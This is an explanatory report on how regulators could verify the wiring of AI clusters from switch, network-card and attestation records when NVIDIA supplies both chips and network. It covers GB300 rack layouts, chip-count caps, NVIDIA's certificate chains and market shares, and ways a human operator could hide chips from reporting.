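# Independent evidence of how AI clusters are wired when NVIDIA supplies both the chips and the network

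## How AI chips are connected, and why a regulator would want proof of it

An AI cluster is a group of computers that work together on one job, such as training a large language model. AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the calculation, and a big training job needs thousands of them. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the network between them limits what the cluster can do. Cluster topology is the layout of that network, meaning which chips connect to which, over what links and at what bandwidth (how much data a link can carry per second).

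A regulator may one day ask an operator, the company or state that runs a cluster, to prove how the cluster's chips are connected. The network equipment could supply that proof, since switches, network cards and management software already hold information about their own connections. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, also makes this equipment. When an operator buys both from NVIDIA, one company vouches for the chips and for the equipment that records how they connect. Little published work addresses this situation directly, though a fair amount covers verifying AI hardware in general.

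### One rack as an example

The GB300 NVL72 is NVIDIA's design for a full rack of AI computing equipment. It holds 18 compute trays, each effectively a server. The counts below come from *Appendix B* of an NVIDIA reference architecture, a recommended design for customers and system builders that covers installations of one to eight racks.

| Component | Per tray | One rack | Eight racks |
|---|---|---|---|
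| Compute trays | – | 18 | 144 |
| GPUs (Blackwell Ultra) | 4 | 72 | 576 |
| CPUs (Grace) | 2 | 36 | 288 |
| ConnectX-8 network cards | 4 | 72 | 576 |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 1 | 18 | 144 |

Inside the rack, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link technology, which forms the scale-up fabric, the very fast network that joins chips within a rack or similar unit. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, nine switch trays hold two NVLink switch chips each, and every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch chip, at up to 1,800 gigabytes per second per GPU. Cisco, which publishes its own design around the same rack, describes the 72 GPUs as a single memory domain.

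Data bound for a GPU in another rack leaves through a ConnectX-8, a card (NIC) that connects a server to the network. The rack has one for every GPU. These cards and the InfiniBand or Ethernet switches they plug into form the scale-out fabric, which joins servers and racks into a cluster. According to NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, each card has two ports and carries 800 gigabits per second in total. That is 100 gigabytes per second, roughly a tenth of the NVLink rate or less. Scale-out fabrics generally reach far more devices than scale-up ones, but at much lower bandwidth per GPU, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) notes. The paper also says that electrical links limit a scale-up unit to about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, while optical links could take it past 1,152, so the boundary between scale-up and scale-out may move. A rule written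 in terms of racks would then permit something quite different from what its drafters intended.

The BlueField-3 is a DPU, a NIC with its own processors and software. It carries the rack's traffic to and from storage, customers and the internet. In the mode NVIDIA uses for this design, data arriving through the DPU passes through a virtual switch on the DPU's processors before it reaches the server, so the DPU could keep a record that the server's software does not control. But traffic between GPUs does not normally go through the DPU, so the record would cover what entered and left a tray and would be poor evidence of which GPUs trained a model together.

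### Why topology matters to a rule on AI

Rules on AI have tended to use computation as a rough measure of how capable and risky a model might be. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, told developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To check such a report, a regulator could have each chip meter its own activity and sign the reading. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of accounting and its main gap, which is that the total is right only if it includes every chip.

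Suppose an operator trains a model on all eight racks in the table but submits readings from only one. Every signature is genuine and every reading is accurate, but the reported total is an eighth of the actual total. Better meters would not reveal the omission, but evidence that 576 GPUs shared a network would, because the operator submitted only 72 readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a harder case, in which the operator builds a cluster from some chips that follow the reporting protocol and some that lack it. A useful map of the cluster therefore has to include chips that produce no reports.

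Some proposals go further and would limit how many chips an operator may connect. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In the "fixed set", a manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. Each chip can exchange data at high bandwidth only with the others in its pod, and links out of the pod are very slow. O'Gara and colleagues credit this design to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024). In the "adjustable cap", which has no permanent pod, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more than a set number of chips. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can authorize a change to that number.

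*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that slow links between pods would stop training but not ordinary use of a model, because training has to send far more data across them. Pods that train one model together, each on its own share of the data, must exchange gradients (the corrections to the model's weights), and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. A finished model in use takes in and produces only text, in small units called tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. That takes 20 seconds over a single ConnectX-8 at full speed and almost four and a half hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. A thousand tokens, at four bytes each, would cross the same slow link in well under a millisecond.

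There are ways around such limits. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker would not have to tamper with every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Data could also travel through the server's CPU, though more slowly. A fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain, since chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators need to swap them.

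The larger doubt is whether training needs fast links. Researchers keep improving methods for training across slow connections, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect as a result. That is a serious problem for caps. It also makes counting chips harder, but I don't think it makes counting impossible, because a regulator can still count chips that share slow links as long as the map includes those links and does not treat them as the edge of the cluster.

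### The law so far

No US law or export rule in force at the start of December 2026 appears to require operators to attest to how their clusters are wired. The closest proposal, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a mechanism to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip could each serve as that mechanism (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Chip measures were still only candidates for the annual defense bill on December 3, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*,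 2026).

Proof of where chips are does not show how they are connected. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. An address may be enough for that purpose, but 576 GPUs at one address could be eight unconnected racks or a single cluster.

The newest US export rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That requirement depends on who the customer is, regardless of how the chips are connected. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes work on hardware that would enforce limits by itself as still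 mostly policy proposals.

### What a switch or network card can report

A topology witness is a device or program, other than the AI chip, whose signed record serves as evidence of cluster topology. In the GB300 example, the candidates include the NVLink switches, the ConnectX-8 cards, the scale-out fabric switches, and the fabric manager, software that configures and monitors a network. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, is a candidate from outside the network.

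According to O'Gara and colleagues, the built-in devices all have limited information about the cluster. NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A server's CPU has access to its own network interfaces but may have no information about the cluster as a whole.

This hardly matters within a rack, because each NVLink switch chip has a link to all 72 GPUs and could in principle list every one. It matters more in the scale-out fabric, which has a leaf-spine layout. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes this layout, in which network cards plug into leaf switches and spine switches join the leaves. A leaf switch has information about its own cards and the spines above it, while a spine switch has information about leaf switches but not about GPUs.

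In the eight-rack version of the design, the network for traffic between GPUs has 576 cards and 44 switches. By the counts in NVIDIA's parts list, 1,152 fiber cables run from cards to switches and another 1,152 run between switches. Each of those 620 devices has a record of only part of the wiring, so someone has to collect the records and join them. For example, card A's record lists leaf switch L, L's lists spine switch S, S's lists leaf switch M, and M's lists card B. Together, these records show a path from the GPU behind A to the GPU behind B, which can be no faster than its slowest link. Developers of the most advanced models use clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which have far more records to join.

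The fragments overlap because a cable has two ends, so two devices should record it. A disagreement between their records is a sign of a fault or tampering. Omissions are harder to catch. If an operator adds a switch without declaring it, the switch will show up only as a neighbor in other devices' records. If the operator can also withhold or falsify those records, the map will look complete without the switch.

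Management software already assembles this kind of map for the operator's own use, as NVIDIA's UFM does for the network. O'Gara and colleagues think such software may be the easiest source of evidence when the operator cooperates. They are unsure that a regulator could depend on it otherwise, because tampering might take little effort, and because clusters differ in layout and often mix suppliers with different tools.

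### How a device proves what it is

A list of neighbors is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which device produced it and what software that device was running. The usual way to establish this is remote attestation, in which a device signs a report of its identity and software state, and someone elsewhere checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved.

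A leaf switch, for example, can be the attester. As it starts up, its root of trust, the protected hardware that holds its signing key, measures the firmware by computing a short digital fingerprint of it. The switch signs the fingerprint to produce its evidence. The endorser, normally the manufacturer, has already issued a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine switch. The reference value provider, normally also the manufacturer, publishes the fingerprints of correct firmware. A verifier, perhaps a laboratory working for the regulator, checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against the published list. The regulator, as the relying party, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to accept the switch's record.

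If the check succeeds, the regulator has good reason to believe that a genuine switch is running firmware its maker approves. The regulator still relies on whoever wrote that firmware to make it record the switch's neighbors correctly. The switch must also include its list of neighbors in the evidence it signs. The architecture allows this, since evidence may include configuration data and telemetry as well as firmware measurements. It also allows one organization to hold several roles at once, as NVIDIA does for much of its own equipment.

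Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "composite device", which is similar to a cluster. Their example is a large router made of many modules, each of which produces evidence about itself. One module, the lead attester, collects that evidence, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole, and sends everything to the verifier. In a cluster, the lead attester might be a fabric manager. A regulator who received only the fabric manager's finished map would have to trust it for every connection. With each device's signed list of neighbors as well, the regulator could rebuild the map and compare the two versions. Nobody has yet settled how to do this for AI clusters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists remote attestation of machines made of many separate components as an unsolved problem, and suggests starting with Caliptra and OpenTitan, two projects to build open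 roots of trust.

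## How much of an AI cluster NVIDIA supplies

Some operators buy only GPUs from NVIDIA, and others buy nearly the whole cluster. Sales figures give an idea of how common each choice is. They are a rough guide to who controls the evidence, though, because the company that builds a device does not always choose its software or check its reports. Five kinds of control matter, and one firm can hold any number of them:

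- Chip design. The designer decides what an AI chip can record about its own links.
- Network hardware design. The designer of a switch, NIC or DPU decides what the device can detect and how it protects its keys.
- Firmware signing. A device with a secure startup process refuses firmware that lacks a valid signature, so the holder of the signing key decides what the device runs.
- Management software. Its developer decides what the operator's map of the network includes.
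- Attestation checking. Whoever runs the verifier decides whether a device's report passes.

Single-vendor control means that one company holds all five, for every AI chip and every topology witness that a regulator relies on. Anything less is partial control, which the brand on a device may not reveal. Cisco's N9100 switch, for example, contains an NVIDIA switching chip but runs either Cisco's operating system or the open-source SONiC.

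### GPUs and NVLink

NVIDIA's position is strongest in chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue came from data centers. Its market share is harder to measure. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts sales of GPU servers at $87.4 billion for the second quarter, but that total covers every GPU maker and includes the rest of the server. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that NVIDIA's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves made up much of the remainder.

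NVIDIA designs both ends of every NVLink connection inside its racks. A GB300 rack has 1,296 of these links (72 GPUs with 18 each), and no other firm sells a switch for them.

Ethernet is starting to compete with NVLink for scale-up fabrics. In January 2026 the market research firm Dell'Oro expected NVLink to remain prevalent in the near term and Ethernet to win in the long run, according to Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro*. By the third quarter, Ethernet for scale-up was in volume production (Dell'Oro Group, *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026*, 2026). Arista, a maker of Ethernet switches, and partners including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft are promoting it as an alternative to NVLink (Cooney, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric*, 2026). This gives designers of competing chips a way to build large racks without NVIDIA, but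 NVIDIA still supplies the links in a GB300.

NVIDIA has also partly opened NVLink to other companies. Under NVLink Fusion, announced in May 2025, they can design either CPUs that attach to NVIDIA's GPUs or AI chips that join an NVLink fabric. Fujitsu and Qualcomm signed up early to make CPUs, and Intel followed in September 2025. That December, Amazon said it was designing its Trainium4 AI chip to support NVLink Fusion.

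NVIDIA keeps control of the NVLink switches and the link technology, which it licenses to its partners. A rack of Trainium4 chips on NVLink would therefore combine Amazon's AI chips with NVIDIA's switches, whereas both come from NVIDIA in a GB300 rack. The separation would be incomplete because the part of each Amazon chip that communicates with the switch would still use NVIDIA's link technology. A flaw in that technology could affect the records at both ends of a link.

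### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Operators have more choice in the scale-out fabric because many companies sell Ethernet switches, though InfiniBand is in practice an NVIDIA product. Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). But InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same quarter as operators installed NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*.

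A cluster can move to Ethernet and still buy its network from NVIDIA, which sells its own version, Spectrum-X, made up of Spectrum switches, NVIDIA's network cards or DPUs, and its cables. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presents its newest Ethernet switch as the backbone for very large sites built on Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

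IDC, another market research firm, publishes NVIDIA's Ethernet switch revenue and its share of the data-center segment. The figures below come from IDC (2025), Butler and Jirovsky (2025), IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026) and IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026).

| Quarter | NVIDIA's Ethernet switch revenue | Share of data-center segment |
|---|---|---|
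| April–June 2025 | $2.3 billion | 25.9% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.0 billion | 11.6% |
| October–December 2025 | $1.5 billion | 15.2% |
| January–March 2026 | $2.1 billion | 21.5% |

NVIDIA's 21.5% share is of the $10.0 billion that buyers spent on Ethernet switches for data centers. The $15.4 billion in some headlines is the whole Ethernet switch market, including equipment for offices and campuses, and NVIDIA's share of that was about 14%. *NVIDIA Quietly Claims Top Spot In The Datacenter Ethernet Switching Market* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the larger sum in its headline as the size of the data-center segment. *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (Morgan, 2026) gives the same split as IDC.

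IDC describes the first quarter of 2026 as the first time that NVIDIA led the segment. NVIDIA was only about $80 million ahead of Arista, which had a 20.7% share. The claim also conflicts with IDC's September 2025 report, which gave NVIDIA the highest share for April to June of that year. A later revision may explain the conflict, since IDC's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to slightly more than the $32.5 billion it now gives for the year. NVIDIA's share more than halved from one quarter to the next in 2025, so a regulator should not read much into a single quarter's ranking.

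Dell'Oro counts only switches for AI clusters and ranks the suppliers differently. It put Celestica first in both the first and second quarters of 2026, followed in the second quarter by NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds switches, many of them with Broadcom chips, for large cloud companies. IDC's older releases grouped such manufacturers together, and the group had 19.6% of the data-center segment in the second quarter of 2025 (The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching*).

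These figures allow a rough estimate of NVIDIA's share of all scale-out switches in AI clusters. NVIDIA and Celestica together had nearly half of the Ethernet sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025). If that still held in early 2026, with Celestica ahead, NVIDIA had less than a quarter of the Ethernet sales. Adding InfiniBand, which was a third of all sales, brings NVIDIA's total to no more than half. The total would be about 43% if NVIDIA had only 15% of the Ethernet sales.

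### Network cards and DPUs

Switch sales figures leave out much of what NVIDIA sells for networks. As Morgan points out, IDC's totals exclude NICs, DPUs and cables. NVIDIA reported $8.2 billion of networking revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, about eight times the Ethernet switch sales IDC counted for NVIDIA over nearly the same months. The rest included NVLink, InfiniBand and network cards.

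Network cards (NICs) are important evidence because they are the only devices in the scale-out fabric that sit in the same server as the GPU, and they can link a particular server to a particular switch port. Broadcom and AMD sell competing cards, and Amazon designs its own. But an operator that chooses another firm's switches may still buy NVIDIA's ConnectX cards.

### Management software

An InfiniBand network cannot carry ordinary traffic until a program called a subnet manager has configured it. The program has to map the network by finding every switch and card, then give each port an address and load each switch with a table of where to send data. NVIDIA includes a subnet manager in UFM, its management product for InfiniBand, but the operator does not strictly need UFM because there is an open-source alternative, OpenSM.

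In a GB300 rack, comparable NVIDIA software runs on the NVLink switch trays. It can divide the 72 GPUs into groups that cannot communicate with each other over NVLink, even though all the GPUs are cabled to the same switches. The operator can later change the groups without changing the cables. A regulator reading a map from this software would need to know whether it showed the wiring or only the connections allowed at that moment. Under a cap on how many chips an operator may connect, a map of the wiring could show 72 connected chips where a map of the allowed connections showed four.

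Controlling this software gives NVIDIA less power than signing firmware does in one respect, because the operator runs the software and can tamper with it. But if NVIDIA's program omits a type of device from its map, because of a bug or by design, the map of every cluster that uses the program will have the same gap, and comparing those maps would not reveal it.

Ethernet does not need a central program of this kind. Each switch runs its own operating system and can identify its neighbors from short messages they send over their cables. NVIDIA sells an operating system for its switches, Cumulus Linux, but customers can install others. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026) accepts that this choice, along with standard Ethernet protocols, partly supports NVIDIA's claim of openness. The analysts doubt that it settles whether customers depend on NVIDIA, because the company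 designs its GPUs, switches, cards and software to work as one system.

Evidence that an operator runs SONiC on a Spectrum switch shows that the operator, not NVIDIA, chose the operating system, but NVIDIA still designed the switch.

### The Mellanox purchase and the competition inquiries

NVIDIA developed NVLink itself and acquired most of its other networking products. In April 2020 it completed the purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli network equipment company, for about $7 billion. Mellanox was the main supplier of InfiniBand and also made Spectrum Ethernet switches, ConnectX cards and BlueField DPUs. NVIDIA bought Cumulus Networks, the developer of Cumulus Linux, the same year. Before these purchases, an operator with NVIDIA GPUs on an InfiniBand network used chips and switches from two separate companies.

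China's competition regulator approved the Mellanox purchase on conditions. NVIDIA could not force customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together, and had to keep each working with other companies' products. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken both the antimonopoly law and the conditions, and said it would continue investigating.

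The European Commission had cleared the purchase without conditions in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Commission was asking NVIDIA's customers and competitors whether the company bundled its products. A separate inquiry by France's competition authority became public after a raid in September 2023. In the United States, The Information reported in August 2024 that the Justice Department was asking whether NVIDIA charged more for network equipment when a customer also wanted AI chips from AMD or Intel. By the end of 2025, neither the European authorities nor the Justice Department had announced charges.

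These inquiries concern prices and market access rather than attestation, but they could still affect it. A ban on bundling would make it easier for an operator to use another company's switches with NVIDIA's GPUs, which would give a regulator records from a second firm. NVIDIA would still sign the firmware for its own devices.

### Common mixes

In the most uniform clusters, NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, NVLink, network cards and scale-out switches (either InfiniBand or Spectrum-X). This gives NVIDIA the first three kinds of control throughout the cluster. NVIDIA usually supplies the management software too, and it offers a service that checks attestations from its own devices. These clusters come closest to single-vendor control, although an operator or regulator could choose a different verifier.

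Other operators connect NVIDIA's GPUs through another company's Ethernet switches. In 2024, Meta described two clusters of 24,576 NVIDIA GPUs each. One used NVIDIA's InfiniBand, and the other used Ethernet, with switches from Arista and others that Meta designed itself.

If the operator of the eight-rack GB300 installation replaced all 44 scale-out switches with another firm's and kept NVIDIA's cards, the 1,152 cables between cards and switches would each have an NVIDIA card at one end and the other firm's switch at the other. Another 1,152 cables between switches would have the new firm's equipment at both ends. All 10,368 NVLink connections inside the racks would still be NVIDIA's alone. The change would help most in determining which racks work together, but would not help determine how each rack is wired inside.

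Google and Amazon build some clusters from chips they design themselves, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Clusters can also be built from AMD's GPUs. NVIDIA may still supply part of the network in a cluster that does not use its chips, as it would in a Trainium4 rack that used NVLink.

There is no public census of clusters by type, but market figures support a rough guess. NVIDIA's chips provide an estimated 60% or slightly more of the world's AI computing capacity, and the company has 43% to 50% of scale-out switch sales. If spending on switches rose in step with capacity, most of the capacity on NVIDIA chips would also use NVIDIA switches. But the sales figures probably overstate NVIDIA's share of the network, because InfiniBand tends to cost more than Ethernet and Google's TPUs rely heavily on Google's own links. With some allowance for that, perhaps two-fifths of the world's AI capacity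 runs on NVIDIA GPUs with NVIDIA switches, one-fifth on NVIDIA GPUs with another firm's Ethernet, and two-fifths on other chips. Each figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, partly because the capacity estimate covers chips already installed while the switch figures cover new sales.

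## How NVIDIA vouches for its own equipment, and what outsiders can check

Many NVIDIA devices can already sign reports about themselves, and a regulator who wanted evidence from an all-NVIDIA cluster could build on these. The reports are meant to show that a device is genuine and runs the correct firmware. They contain almost nothing about how devices connect, except for the reports used in one check that NVIDIA wrote for an older generation of GPU servers.

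### Attesting a switch tray

Like its successor, the GB300, the GB200 NVL72 rack keeps its NVLink switch chips in separate trays, two to a tray. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains how to attest one of these trays. Each tray also contains a CPU that runs the switch's operating system, an FPGA (a chip with reprogrammable circuits), and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for managing the tray remotely.

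Each of these five components has its own root of trust, which measures the component's firmware. It measures both of the flash memories that hold the firmware, so tampering with the spare copy should show up too. The tray also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip that records how the operating system started.

An attestation goes like this:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC over the network and asks which components can attest. The BMC returns a list of five.
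2. For each component, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and asks for all the measurements.
3. The BMC passes the request to the component's root of trust using SPDM, a standard protocol for this purpose. The root of trust signs its measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that nothing else in the tray can read.
4. The verifier downloads the signed measurements from the BMC, along with the certificates for the key.
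5. The verifier sends another nonce to the switch's operating system, through a different network port, and receives a quote, which is the TPM's signed summary of the startup measurements. The BMC cannot supply this.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, certificates and nonces, then compares the measurements with the published reference values.

The BMC only relays the other components' measurements. It cannot alter them without invalidating a signature, but it could leave a component off the list, so the verifier has to know in advance to expect five.

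The nonce prevents an operator from replaying an old report. But NVIDIA also lets a verifier collect the same measurements through the switch's operating system, where the nonce is optional and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't send one. A regulator should always send its own, since a report with any other nonce might date from before the operator changed the firmware.

A rack with nine of these trays would produce 45 signed sets of measurements and nine TPM quotes. The signatures don't by themselves show that all 54 came from one rack, or that a particular TPM is in the same tray as a particular switch chip. An operator with a spare tray could mix its reports with those from the rack. To prevent this, the regulator would need a list, from NVIDIA or from an inspection, of which keys belong together.

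### Who certifies the keys

The TPM signs its quotes with an attestation key that NVIDIA installs before the tray ships. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a four-level hierarchy with this key at the bottom. A certificate authority at the factory certifies the key, an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters certifies the factory authority, and NVIDIA's identity root certifies the intermediate authority. The root certifies itself, so a verifier needs a trustworthy copy of it from somewhere else.

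The TPM's manufacturer certifies a different key, the endorsement key, which can decrypt but can't sign. A verifier usually tests such a key by encrypting a secret that only that TPM can recover. If the TPM returns the secret, it must be the chip that its manufacturer certified. TPM standards allow a version of this test that also shows the attestation key is inside the same chip. A regulator could in principle use that version to confirm that a quote came from a genuine TPM without relying on NVIDIA's certificates. The commands that NVIDIA documents for the switch cover only the attestation key's certificate and the quotes, so somebody would have to add support for the test.

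Even then, the regulator would depend on NVIDIA for the content of the quote. A TPM stores the measurements that the startup firmware sends it, without inspecting the tray itself, and NVIDIA supplies that firmware.

According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), the other roots of trust in the tray have certificates that all lead to an NVIDIA root, and they do not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

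The arrangement for GPUs is similar. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traced the certificate chain for an H100, a GPU from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and found five certificates ending in an NVIDIA root. The GPU supplies the lowest two and NVIDIA's driver supplies the others. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, in case an attacker controls the driver. Network cards and DPUs also leave the factory with NVIDIA's certificates. On the BlueField-3 DPU, the chain has six levels, and the device generates the last two each time it starts (NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*).

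These documents show that NVIDIA owns the certificate chains for the GPUs, NVLink switches, NICs and DPUs, but not whether those chains share a root certificate. Some of the root names differ. The root for the GB200 tray's TPM is the "Nvidia Identity Root CA", while switch trays for the newer Vera Rubin racks use the "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA", according to NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*. Anyone with one device of each kind could check whether the roots are the same by comparing the certificates' fingerprints. If a thief took a root's key, the damage would spread to more kinds of device if they shared that root. Sharing a root would make little difference to a regulator worried about NVIDIA itself, because the company could issue a certificate under any of its roots.

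For its networking products, NVIDIA describes itself as both the endorser, which certifies keys, and the reference value provider, which publishes the correct measurements. It says this arrangement helps others build their own verifiers. NVIDIA also runs a verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), along with a service that provides reference values and another that reports whether a certificate is still valid. A customer who uses all of these relies on NVIDIA to confirm that its own device is running its own firmware. This helps protect against a dishonest operator or a counterfeiter, but not against a mistake by NVIDIA.

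### What the signed reports cover

The switch tray's reports have gaps even as evidence of what software the tray runs. During startup, the TPM collects measurements in numbered registers, and NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight of them. NVIDIA published reference values for only two, which cover the core startup firmware and the secure boot policy (the rules on whose signatures the tray will accept). There is no reference value for register 4, which measures the boot loaders, the programs that start the operating system. Secure boot makes this less serious, since a boot loader without an accepted signature should not run. A regulator could also compare trays with the same software version and investigate any with a different boot loader measurement, but this would miss a change an operator made to every tray.

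None of these measurements describes cabling. Neither do the reference values for the ConnectX-7 network card in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, which are a format version and the hashes of four firmware stages.

| Signed report | What it measures | Devices it identifies at the other end of a link |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 switch tray, roots of trust | Firmware of the BMC, CPU, FPGA and switch chips | None |
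| GB200 switch tray, TPM | Startup firmware, settings and boot loaders | None |
| ConnectX-7 network card | Four stages of firmware | None |
| H100 GPU in a multi-GPU server | Firmware and driver | NVLink switches (optional) |
| NVLink switch in the same server | Firmware | GPUs (optional) |

Suppose an operator declares two GB300 racks as separate clusters, then connects them with new cables and an undeclared switch. The firmware in the declared devices hasn't changed, so they all pass attestation with the same measurements as before. A regulator who received only those results couldn't tell that the racks had been connected.

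Part of the reason is that cabling fits badly into a system based on reference values. NVIDIA can publish one correct hash for a firmware version because every card running it should produce the same hash, but it can't publish a card's correct neighbors, which depend on where the customer plugged it in and change whenever a technician moves a cable. A verifier would have to compare the card's list of neighbors with the list from the switch at the other end, or with a plan the operator had filed earlier.

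NVIDIA could probably use a firmware update to make each device report a signed list of the devices it is cabled to, though updating millions of installed devices would be a large job. The SPDM format does not appear to prevent this, since its measurements can include configuration as well as firmware. The switch chip for the newest version of NVLink already reports a hash of some of its configuration, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*. Switches and network cards can also identify what is at the other end of a cable.

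NVIDIA has a separate tool for checking cables, the UFM Cable Validation Tool. It uses software agents on switches and servers to compare the actual connections with an expected topology, and it also works on switches that run SONiC. The results are close to what a regulator would want to know, but the tool is for the operator's own maintenance. The operator could edit the results before handing them over, unless the agents signed them with keys the operator couldn't reach.

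### A check in which GPUs and switches identify each other

The closest thing NVIDIA has to evidence of how its equipment is wired is part of Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with several Hopper GPUs. In this mode, one customer's virtual machine gets all the GPUs in a server, and the hardware keeps the server's owner from reading the customer's data. The server encrypts data moving between the CPU and a GPU but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

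A reply to a customer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, acknowledges that a physical attacker could read the NVLink traffic. It adds that the attacker would need rare equipment and would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that NVIDIA made this trade-off for speed. Because the traffic is unencrypted, customers have good reason to care which devices are on the NVLink fabric, which is probably why the mode includes a topology check.

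According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the verification tool first counts the GPUs and switches in the server and confirms that each is in the right mode. It then attests all the GPUs, and then all the switches. If every device passes, the tool checks that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration", and only then marks the GPUs as ready for work. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, a server with eight GPUs and four switches passes every stage, including the topology check.

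The architecture page doesn't state the exact rule for this last stage, but NVIDIA's lists of claims indicate what information is available to it. Claims are the separate findings that a verifier extracts from a report. A GPU's claims can include identifiers for the switches it connects to (NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*), and a switch's claims can include its own identifier and those of its GPUs (NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*). When these optional fields are present, the GPU and switch reports therefore identify each other. Both fields appear only in version 3.0 of the claims, not in version 2.0.

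A regulator could use these claims to check whether an operator has left out or substituted GPUs. If each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches, the server has 32 GPU-switch pairs. Each pair should appear twice, once in a GPU's report and once in a switch's, for a total of 64 entries. If the operator tries to hide two GPUs by submitting reports from only the other six, the four switches' reports will still list eight, so the omission will be obvious. If the operator instead fills the gap with reports from two GPUs in another server, those reports will list that server's switches, whose identifiers match none of the four.

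A verifier can find a switch in the GPUs' lists more easily than a GPU in a switch's list, because the claims include the switch's own identifier. For a GPU, the claims have no field with a matching name, only a general device ID, so the verifier may need the original report to match the GPU to an entry in a switch's list. The count of eight is informative even without that match.

The example also shows why a regulator could not rely on the tool's output alone. The operator runs the tool with administrator rights and could forge the output, which is only a few lines of text. The regulator would need the devices' signed reports, made with a nonce it chose, and would have to run the comparison itself. It would also have to confirm that the neighbor identifiers come from the part of the report that the device signs. NVIDIA's tool uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, so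 it describes them at slightly different moments. This hardly matters when the chips are connected on a circuit board, but it could matter if they are connected by cables, because a technician could move a cable between the two reports.

NVIDIA's *ppcie architecture* describes a current version of the tool that can load switch evidence from a file, which should make it easier to check reports away from the server that produced them. But users can't configure the policy files that determine whether a device passes, so a regulator with different rules would have to adapt the code or write its own.

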